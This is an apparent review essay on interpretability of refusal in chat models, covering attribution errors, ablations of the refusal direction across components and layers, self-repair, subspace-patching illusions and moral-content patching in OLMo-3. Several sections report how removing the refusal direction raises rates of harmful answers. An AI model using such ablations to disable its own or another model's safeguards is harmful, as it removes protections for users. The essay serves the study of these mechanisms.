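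The divisor depends on all the heads together, but it is known once the model has processed the prompt, so the correction is exact. The correction changed the ratio for OLMo-3 from 3.05 to 0.9999. The figures of 11.7%, 45% and 38% come from the corrected calculation.

The error scaled the contributions by different factors, because each attention block and each MLP has its own divisor. The MLPs' share appeared to be 23% before the correction and was 38% after it. Dividing every contribution by 3.05 would have removed the overshoot but left the MLPs' share at 23%.

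The original check missed the error because it required only that the ratio be at least 0.90. That limit can catch missing contributions, but a ratio of 3.05 passes. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. This still tests only the total, so in the example, assigning 2/3 to the wrong head and 1/3 to the other would pass with a ratio of exactly 1.

Llama-3.1 normalizes the input to each block instead of the output, and the same calculation gave 1.0008 without any correction. Reblitz-Richardson showed the error only on OLMo-3, but it should affect any model that normalizes outputs this way. Ablations and patches avoid it because they run the actual model, including the normalization.

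### Removing the signal from groups of components

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, tested groups of components in four other chat models, counting each whole attention block and each whole MLP as one component. They first removed the refusal direction from the output of every component before a chosen layer. They then restored components one by one, starting with those that mattered least, and stopped when restoring another would noticeably weaken the effect of the removal.

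Editing 28% to 48% of the components reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream at that layer. This is consistent with the many heads found in OLMo-3, because each attention block contains many heads.

The selected components accounted for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction itself. A threshold would explain the difference, since an ablation only has to bring the total signal below it. The remaining components could then contribute to every refusal and still not be selected.

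Siu and colleagues also edited only the components outside the selected group. Harmful answers stayed rare in Gemma 2 2B (1.6%) and Phi-4-Mini (3.3%), but reached 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. They interpret the higher rates as a sign that Mistral and Qwen encode refusal more redundantly.

"Spread out" may describe the signal better than "redundant". Most refusals stopped when the selected group lost its signal, so the components outside the group were not a complete backup. Some refusals in Qwen3-4B seem to need contributions from both sets. For example, if the threshold for refusal is 6 and each set contributes 5, both are necessary.

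A component's direct contribution also failed to predict its role in the ablation. Leaving two MLPs in Qwen3-4B out of the edited group, which restores their normal output, would have lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points. It should have made refusal less likely, since both MLPs wrote against the refusal direction on average. This may be because their output changes once the other components have lost the signal.

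### Leaving out the layer that seemed most important

A forum post from 2026 reports a related test on Llama-3.1-8B. Its author computed a refusal direction for each layer from 297 harmful and 297 harmless requests, and found one layer whose direction removed the most refusals by itself. The author then compared three ablations on 100 harmful requests:

| Ablation | Replies without refusal phrases | Average refusal score |
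|---|---|---|
| The best layer's direction, removed at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at the best layer | 98% | −0.96 |

Leaving out the best layer made no difference, and the author concluded that no single layer is necessary for refusal. The percentages are too close to 100% to show a small difference, but the refusal scores, which are continuous, also barely changed.

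The experiment still does not fully support the conclusion. The ablation at the next layer can remove whatever the exempt layer leaves along the refusal direction. The result therefore shows only that editing the best layer is unnecessary when the other 31 layers are edited. Testing whether the model needs that layer's contribution would require removing only what that layer adds.

The post informally tests one model and identifies refusals by matching phrases, although its author read the few remaining "refusals" and found that they were false matches. It still helps explain why Reblitz-Richardson's edit of a single layer left about half of this model's refusals in place. Edits throughout the model removed nearly all refusals, which suggests that later layers had written the direction back after the single-layer edit, though the two experiments used different requests.

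### Compensation after an ablation

In the five-head example, ablating one head does not change the output of the others. Refusal survives because the intact model already had more signal than refusal requires. By contrast, compensation, which researchers call self-repair, occurs when another component changes its output in response to the ablation.

Normalization can automatically increase the contributions of the heads that survive an ablation. In the example with two heads, ablating the head that produces (2, 1) leaves (1, 2), whose root mean square is about 1.58 instead of 3. The surviving head's output is unchanged, but dividing it by this smaller number raises its contribution along r from 0.33 to 1/1.58, or 0.63. The total falls from 1 to 0.63, a drop of 0.37, although the ablated head had contributed 0.67.

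*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes earlier findings of other forms of self-repair. In GPT-2 small, ablating the heads that supply the right name in the Mary and John sentences caused backup heads to contribute more and opposing heads to contribute less. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs normally suppress the leading prediction.

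In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalization and part to a small number of neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated. They considered self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation.

### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair comes from counterweights, components that already oppose a signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes the opposition. A true backup would instead stay inactive until the signal disappeared. A single ablation cannot distinguish the two:

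| | Main component | Other components | Counterweight or backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, intact | 6 | 3 | −2 | 7 |
| Counterweight, main component ablated | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, intact | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Backup, main component ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In both cases, removing a contribution of 6 lowers the total by only 4. A partial ablation can distinguish the two cases. If the main component is reduced to 3, a counterweight shrinks proportionally to −1, and the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. If there is instead a backup that has not yet switched on, it contributes nothing, and the total is 3 + 1 = 4.

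Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four chat models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the intact value, 0 is halfway to the value for a matched statement with the opposite answer, and −1 is that statement's value. They then measured the contribution E of each later component and fitted a straight line:

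E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is how strongly that contribution responds to the dose. A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises as the signal falls.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each of the 81 later components at doses of 1, 0 and −1. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of these were counterweights. At the half doses, the lines' predictions were typically off by 9% of a component's range. A component that switched on only after losing most of the signal would have produced a bend. The good fit between −1 and 1 counts against that kind of backup, though other smooth curves might fit as well. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

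The experiment covered one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. The proportion of counterweights could be very different for refusal. But the dose scale shows why estimates of repair from ordinary ablations are hard to compare. For a refused request in models A and B from the previous section, the dose that corresponds to inserting zero is

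(0 − midpoint) / (half the difference between refused and answered)

This is (0 − 3.9)/2.5 = −1.56 in model A and (0 + 6.1)/2.5 = 2.44 in model B. Zero ablation therefore more than reverses the signal in A and more than doubles it in B. A counterweight would push towards refusal in A, which looks like repair, and would push harder against refusal in B. Both doses lie outside the range where Ahmad and colleagues established that the response is linear, so its size is uncertain.

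*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked compensation in the small model Pythia-410M as ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time. One group of heads had opposed the retrieval heads, and its opposition gradually fell to almost nothing, as expected if it served to counterbalance them. A group of backup heads contributed more once all ten retrieval heads were removed, but not when only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads was cut. The backup heads must therefore have responded partly to changes elsewhere in the model.

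Any large disturbance might also trigger compensation, whatever information it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision model, using disturbances that matched each ablation in size and position but were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not just on the size of the disturbance.

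A test on OLMo-3 could combine these methods by removing the leading refusal heads in progressively larger groups, with perturbations of matched size for comparison. Each removal would be followed by measurements of whether the model still refuses and how much the remaining heads contribute along the refusal direction. If the model kept refusing and those contributions stayed the same, the intact model had more signal than it needed. If the contributions rose, partial ablations could show whether they rose steadily as the signal was removed or only after most of it was gone.

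## Subspace patches that act through a pathway the model does not normally use

Interchange patching avoids the arbitrary values of an ablation by copying activations from a real prompt. But a patch along a single direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, which the model may never do on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even when the model does not use that direction for the task.

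### A patch in two dimensions

Suppose an MLP's activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The number a is 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, but it doesn't affect anything later in the model. The MLP adds b to a refusal score, but b is 0 for every request. The rest of the model adds 1 to the score for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, without using this MLP. The model refuses when the score is above zero, so the MLP doesn't affect whether it refuses.

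Now take a harmful request, with activation (2, 0), and patch it into a harmless one, with activation (−2, 0), along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71). The two activations extend 1.41 and −1.41 along v. The patch therefore adds 2.83v, or (2, 2):

(−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The MLP now adds 2 to the score, which rises from −1 to 1, and the model refuses.

| What the patch copies | Patched activation | Refusal score | Reply |
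|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | −1 | Answers |
| a only | (2, 0) | −1 | Answers |
| b only | (−2, 0) | −1 | Answers |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | −1 | Answers |
| The component along the diagonal | (0, 2) | 1 | Refuses |

The diagonal works because it overlaps with a, which differs between the requests, and with b, which affects the output. In Makelov and colleagues' terms, a is "causally disconnected" and b is "dormant". A patch at an angle α to the a axis changes b by 4 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°. An automated search for the most effective direction would therefore pick the diagonal, and a researcher could conclude that the MLP carries the refusal signal.

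### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John sentences described earlier, in which the correct name is the one that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

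They searched for a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the correct output for the other prompt. They ran it on the MLP's activations and on the residual stream after layer 8. For each patch, they measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell and how often the model switched to the other name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

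| What the patch copies | MLP: reduction | MLP: switches | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space cannot affect anything later. The connected part of a direction in this space is what remains after removing its component in those dimensions. In the residual stream, every direction is connected to some later component, so the connected part is instead the part that the three name-copying heads can read.

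The MLP results resemble the two-dimensional example. Patching along the DAS direction has a clear effect, but patching the whole activation does not, and removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of the effect. In the residual stream, the effect remains both when the whole activation is patched and when the disconnected part is removed.

Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by the patch to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference for the correct name even more than the original patch did. Such a direction therefore seems to exist because of where the MLP sits in the network rather than what it has learned. The problem also occurred in larger subspaces. A 100-dimensional patch in the MLP reduced the preference by 62%, but only by 17% once they separated the connected and disconnected parts.

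The same pattern appeared for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patches along DAS directions could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but not after the disconnected part of each direction was removed. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

This result is also relevant to ROME, which changes a fact by editing one MLP's weights. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced ROME's edits with a change along one direction, and this change also failed without its disconnected part. That may explain why ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found.

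Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces to patch in the residual stream, and checking which model components write to and read from a direction as well as how patching it changes the output.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object to both the word "illusion" and the evidence.

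Their main argument concerns distributed representations, in which a network stores a variable as a pattern across many units. The activations that real inputs produce need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that the model uses will usually have a disconnected part. A test that calls a direction illusory because it loses its effect without that part may reject the representations that DAS is supposed to find.

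They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Makelov and colleagues regard (0, 0, 1) as the direction that carries the signal, since patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But this direction also has a disconnected part:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

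The vector (0, −0.4, 0.8) adds 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0 to the output. When Wu and colleagues patch with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone, the output is only 1.8, so the accepted direction seems to fail the test.

However, the output is 1.8 only if (0, 0.4, 0.2) is left at its length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, as patching along a direction requires. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this network rescaling removes it. The rescaled result doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' case either, because patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0), their own example of an illusory direction in this network, also gives 5. The test therefore cannot tell the two directions apart.

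The broader argument doesn't depend on this calculation. Wu and colleagues point out that the axes used to describe a layer are arbitrary, and that one can describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that rotating the axes gives their illusory direction the role the third number had.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experiments weak. GPT-2 gets about 91.6% of the sentences right, and the patch switches the name in only 4.2% of cases, which looks to them like a failure to find any structure. They add that a large percentage drop in preference can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the correct name is still the more likely one.

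In their experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer. They would want to see it work on facts that were not used to train it.

Their own experiments on the name task gave results similar to the original ones. DAS succeeded in about 70% of cases in the residual stream after layer 8, and in 4% in the layer 8 MLP. They also found that the signal was spread across attention heads. DAS never succeeded on any single head in layer 8, and it succeeded in fewer than 20% of cases on the two most important heads together.

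### Where the two sides still differ

The criticism of the factual experiment is persuasive, but it does not apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. The low switching rate is also less damaging than it looks. GPT-2's average preference for the correct name corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change for a single component.

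Both sides doubt that the MLP in layer 8 normally supplies the name signal. They disagree about how to describe a direction that can nevertheless change the answer. In the two-dimensional example, one can write the MLP's output as

b = ½(a + b) − ½(a − b)

For a harmful request, both terms equal 1 and cancel. The MLP could therefore contain two refusal signals of opposite sign, and patching along the diagonal changes only a + b, so the signals no longer cancel. Wu and colleagues would treat such a direction as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. They expect almost every MLP between two communicating components to contain such a direction, and find it implausible that all these MLPs take part in the task.

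The two descriptions predict the same output for a patch, so that output can't be used to choose between them. But Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument about how an unpatched model decides, because b = 2 never occurs without a patch. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is not enough reason to dismiss a direction.

The two sides now disagree less. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract now attributes illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions", but still argues that the problem should be common.

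### Activations outside the normal range

A patch can produce an unusual activation even without a disconnected direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, although each number is normal on its own.

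In experiments on language models, patching along mean differences, DAS and reconstruction with sparse autoencoders all shifted activations away from their normal distribution. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It can make results misleading if it activates units that are inactive on normal inputs, although that may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

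In a small constructed network, even adding a difference in means can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Inputs of class A have activations of either (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B have either (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Its output is 0 for all four normal activations but 0.5 for the new one, and this alone makes the network choose class A.

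### Planting pathways to see which patches use them

In an ordinary model, researchers don't know which successful patches rely on abnormal activity. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit reads a later activation x along a direction u:

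unit = max(0, u·x − threshold)

The threshold is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any test prompt, so the unit stays at zero until an intervention pushes the activation beyond its normal range. Liu and Chen could switch the added units off and check whether a successful intervention still worked. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she".

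DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, these pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, at least for pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range. On the verb task, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but in 47% to 76% in Qwen.

Liu and Chen also ran a restricted search that excluded the 32 highest-variance directions and the direction DAS had found in the original model. On GPT-2, this search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of pronoun examples, and every success depended mainly on a planted pathway.

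In Liu and Chen's experiments, a patched activation's distance from normal activations did not reliably show whether the patch's success depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying such successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These successes tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small shift change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 across both tasks. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses this measure as a safeguard, flagging patched activations that lie far from normal ones before assessing the size of the patch's effect.

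A test of later activity worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

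They then applied this test to the unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity. But when the restricted search in Qwen excluded the direction of highest variance and the original DAS direction, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task relied on such activity, although full patches at the same position never did. Liu and Chen call these 49 candidates, since nobody knows which mechanism the unmodified model uses.

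The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring only about pathways that involve out-of-range units. On the planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of cases with out-of-range units but at most 2.6% of cases with unusual combinations.

When the restricted search in Pythia-6.9B excluded only one high-variance direction and the original DAS direction, none of its 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range activity. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend over many directions, so finding a second effective direction does not by itself indicate an illusion.

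### What a narrow decision channel changes

None of these studies tests whether a narrow decision channel makes the problem more likely, so any answer is an inference from their results.

A narrow channel could increase the risk because it leaves thousands of directions along which activations hardly vary. Any of these that can affect the output is close to dormant. Suppose two requests differ by 20 along a high-variance direction that has no effect on refusal. Along another direction, which does affect refusal, normal values stay within 0.5 of zero. A patch along a direction tilted only 5° from the high-variance one changes the value that affects refusal by

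20 × cos 5° × sin 5° ≈ 1.7

This is more than three times the normal limit. Such conditions are plausible at OLMo-3's decision token, where Reblitz-Richardson found a low participation ratio. If activations varied more evenly across directions, the same tilt would be less likely to push a value out of its range.

Patching the residual stream reduces the risk that the real signal bypasses the patched site, as the refusal signal bypassed the MLP in the two-dimensional example. The residual stream at the decision token contains everything that earlier layers have written there. However, later layers can still read the request at other positions, and Qwen's suspicious successes also came from patching the residual stream at the last token, so choosing that location does not rule the problem out.

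How researchers choose a direction probably matters more than the width of the channel. If v is the difference in means between two groups, patching along v moves the average activation of one group exactly onto that of the other. Individual activations can still end up in unusual places, but the patch cannot shift the average along a dormant direction, whereas a patch along an optimised direction might. The refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues computed from averages should therefore be less exposed to this problem than those that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation.

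Copying the whole residual stream at the decision token is safer still, because the inserted vector comes from a real prompt. Its effect can also be compared with that of narrower patches. If a patch along one direction has a much larger effect than the full patch, as in GPT-2's MLP, it may be acting through a dormant pathway. A modest excess is weaker evidence, since the residual-stream direction that passed the other checks also had a larger effect than the full patch (140.7% against 123.6%). Reblitz-Richardson reports a reconstruction fraction, which is the share of the full patch's effect that a subspace patch transfers, normalised to a scale from 0 to 1. If the normalisation caps values at 1, it would hide cases where the subspace patch has the larger effect.

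## Patching moral content to find what refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson applied the patching method from the previous section to OLMo-3 to find what information about a request drives the refusal signal. If refusal depends on the model's representations of morality in general, copying only those representations from one request to another should change the signal about as much as copying everything. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal depends mainly on a narrower signal of harm. That conclusion rests on this one author's work.

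### Matched requests and partial patches

The experiment uses pairs of requests with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help handling the employer's money honestly. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from the model's run on one request into its run on the other, then measured how far this moved the activation at the decision token along the refusal direction and along the judgement direction.

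A restricted patch copies only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace. If h is the original activation, t is the matching activation from the other request, and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the patched activation is

h' = h + PPᵀ(t − h)

When P spans the whole space, h' equals t and the patch is a full one.

The first complete run used 23 pairs and gave these average shifts:

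| What the patch copies | Shift along refusal | Shift along judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.0833 | +0.0459 |
| The three-dimensional moral subspace | −0.0282 | +0.0237 |
| Everything outside the moral subspace | −0.0636 | – |
| The harm direction only | −0.0261 | – |
| The moral subspace without harm | −0.0133 | – |
| A random three-dimensional subspace | −0.0005 | – |

A negative value in the refusal column means a shift away from refusal.

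These are internal readouts, and a shift in them need not change the model's answer. Answers would have been a poor outcome measure because OLMo-3 rarely refuses such requests. On a separate scale with five levels of harmful intent, from budgeting a paycheck to laundering money, it refused at most about 17% of requests at any level. The experiment therefore studies the refusal signal mostly in requests that the model would probably answer.

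The transfer coefficient divides the effect of a restricted patch by the effect of the full patch. For the moral subspace, the coefficients are

refusal: 0.0282 / 0.0833 = 0.34

judgement: 0.0237 / 0.0459 = 0.52

The moral-subspace patch moves refusal further than judgement in raw terms. But the full patch also moves refusal nearly twice as far as judgement, so only the ratios of the moral-subspace patch's effect to the full patch's effect are comparable.

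Parts of a patch can have opposite effects, so a transfer coefficient can exceed 1 and is not strictly a share. If three parts contribute −6, −7 and +3, the full effect is −10, but patching only the first two gives −13, a coefficient of 1.3. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) therefore treats the full patch as a reference, not an upper limit. In OLMo-3, the effects from inside and outside the moral subspace add up to −0.0918, or 110% of the full effect. The 95% interval is 91% to 135%, so the two effects may well add up to the full effect on average.

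### Comparing effects by their detection limits

An earlier analysis of 11 pairs had led Reblitz-Richardson to the stronger conclusion that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace. The argument was that a patch confined to the moral subspace exceeded its minimum detectable effect while a comparison patch did not. Reblitz-Richardson later withdrew this conclusion because whether an effect exceeds that minimum depends on the noise and the number of pairs as well as the effect's size.

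The figures from the 23 pairs show how such a comparison can go wrong. The minimum detectable effects were 0.0238 for refusal and 0.0086 for judgement, and the moral-subspace patch passed both, with effects of 0.0282 and 0.0237. These limits shrink roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. With the same noise and only 11 pairs, they would have been

refusal: 0.0238 × √(23/11) ≈ 0.034

judgement: 0.0086 × √(23/11) ≈ 0.012

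The same two effects would then have passed the test for judgement and failed it for refusal. A researcher might have concluded that judgement uses the moral subspace and refusal does not, when only the sample size had changed.

The error is well known in other fields. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, show that two variables can have almost the same correlation in two groups of 20 people, yet be significantly correlated in only one. The remedy is to test the difference between the correlations in a single test. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a review of 520 neuroscience articles that found the error in about half of those where it could have occurred.

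Reblitz-Richardson now compares the two transfer coefficients and estimates the uncertainty of their difference with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws pairs at random with replacement and recalculates the difference each time. For the 23 pairs, the difference was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.39. Because this interval includes zero, the data could not show that refusal and judgement use the moral subspace to different degrees.

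### Widening the moral subspace

The next experiment widened the subspace in steps. Reblitz-Richardson took paired moral and neutral texts, calculated the difference in activations for each pair, and found the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. The rank-k subspace is spanned by the top k directions. These directions differ from the three averages that span the original moral subspace, so the rank-3 results differ slightly from the coefficients above.

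Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 48 new pairs of requests, of which 19 passed a screening test, and pooled them with the original 23. The transfer coefficients were:

| Rank | Refusal, all 42 pairs (95% interval) | Refusal, original 23 | Refusal, new 19 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
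| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Judgement transfer keeps rising as the subspace widens, while refusal transfer levels off at about a quarter. The harm-only patch transfers 0.33 on the same 42 pairs, not far above this plateau. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this to mean that refusal uses only the harm information in the moral subspace, so adding more moral directions does not increase refusal transfer once the subspace includes harm. The judgement results serve as a positive control because they show that the wider patches carry information that affects a decision signal.

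At rank 16, refusal transfer is 0.24, and Reblitz-Richardson infers that the other 76% of refusal's causal input lies outside the subspace. The interval for the 0.24 puts that share between 59% and 87%. The results are also summarised by a simple formula in which refusal transfer equals judgement transfer up to a ceiling of 0.25. Judgement transfer is above that ceiling at three of the four ranks, so the formula gives 0.25 for all three, and its close fit adds little to the evidence for a plateau.

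Random subspaces transferred almost nothing at any rank. This was nearly guaranteed if the subspaces were isotropic, because even at rank 16 they would contain on average only 16/4096, or 0.4%, of the squared length of any difference vector.

A high-variance subspace would be a more demanding control. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) used one when copying activations from a language model into a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained version solved 41.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the original solved 18.9%. Copying a subspace related to the model's thinking reproduced 75% of this gap, a high-variance subspace reproduced 22%, and a random one −3%. In the opposite direction, the figures were 50%, 25% and 10%. The task has little in common with refusal, but the high-variance subspace, which is general-purpose, transferred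 about as much as the moral subspace does for refusal in OLMo-3. Without the same control on OLMo-3, the 0.24 could reflect general rather than moral content.

### How much harm accounts for

The harm-only patch transfers a third of the full effect, so by this measure about two-thirds of refusal's input is not along the harm direction. Most of that two-thirds is also outside the moral subspace, and the experiment does not identify what it is. The claim that refusal uses "mainly harm information" is therefore stronger than the patches support.

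Some of the unidentified input may still concern harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary between categories of risk, so a single averaged direction could miss much of what a model represents about specific harms such as embezzlement or poisoning. The input could also come from other differences within the pairs. In another illustrative pair, one request is about making a toxin and the other is about storing cleaning chemicals, so they differ in subject as well as harmfulness.

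The evidence is also mixed for the part of the effect that comes from the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson attributes almost all of that part to harm because the harm-only patch has nearly the same effect as the moral-subspace patch (−0.0261 and −0.0282). But the harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace, so the two patches can have similarly sized effects while copying different information.

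A more direct test removes harm from the moral subspace and patches what remains. If refusal used only the harm information there, this patch should have no effect. Its effect was −0.0133, about half that of the whole moral subspace, with an interval from −0.023 to −0.005. Reblitz-Richardson treats this result as borderline because the effect is smaller than the minimum detectable effect of 0.0238. But the interval excludes zero, so a sizeable part of the moral subspace's effect on refusal may come from something other than harm.

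The plateau could hide effects that cancel out. Refusal transfer dropped from 0.27 to 0.22 when the subspace grew from three directions to eight, which would happen if some of the added directions reduced refusal. The intervals are too wide to distinguish this drop from noise. Patching the added directions one at a time would show whether they have no effect on refusal or effects that cancel out.

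### The gap between refusal and judgement

For the three-dimensional moral subspace, the 42 pairs give a difference of 0.21 between judgement transfer and refusal transfer, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. This still includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson had estimated in advance that about 140 pairs would be necessary to settle the question. The interval is now 0.46 wide, and 140 pairs would narrow it to about

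0.46 × √(42/140) ≈ 0.25

An interval of that width centred on 0.21 would exclude zero.

At rank 16, the gap is twice as large, 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.42, and might be clear even with 42 pairs. But Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gap, and argues instead that the interval for refusal ends at 0.41, well below judgement's 0.66. This treats 0.66 as exact, although it is also an estimate from a limited number of pairs. At rank 3, the interval for refusal extends to 0.48 and so includes judgement's 0.46. The released data contain the shifts for individual pairs, so anyone could calculate the gap's interval without rerunning the model.

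The 19 new pairs in the replication tested refusal but not judgement transfer, which was measured on the same set of pairs in both runs. The refusal curve for the new pairs has a similar shape but is lower, and its interval at the plateau reaches zero. Under the rules set in advance, the result from the new pairs alone is indeterminate.

Refusal clearly responds to something in the patched subspace, and the best estimate is that it responds proportionally less than judgement does. The size of that difference is much less certain, as is the claim that harm explains it.

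### Variance and causal effect

Patching only the first direction in the widening subspace transferred 0.03 for refusal and 0.05 for judgement. Adding two directions with less variance raised these figures to 0.27 and 0.46. A researcher who could study only one direction might reasonably have chosen the first, because it has the most variance and none of the others is more closely aligned with the harm direction (cosine 0.35).

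For a small patch, the effect of copying the component along a direction v is approximately

(v·Δ)(v·g)

where Δ is the difference between the two requests' activations and g describes how sensitive the readout is to changes in the activation. A difference of 10 with a sensitivity of 0.01 has an effect of 0.1, while a difference of 2 with a sensitivity of 0.5 has an effect of 1.

The variance here is a measure of how well v separates moral texts from neutral ones. The patching experiment uses different texts, so the variance measures neither factor. The first direction may therefore have no effect because the paired requests hardly differ along it, or because the readouts are insensitive to it. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the transfer coefficients alone, but they could be by measuring v·Δ for each pair of requests.

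The result also weakens a check that the patches carried moral content. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the average difference between moral and neutral texts each subspace contained, and found 97% at rank 1 and 99% at rank 16. The first direction contains nearly all of that difference but has almost no effect on the readouts, and the directions that do move them add only about two percentage points. The high percentages therefore do not show that the information with a causal effect is moral.

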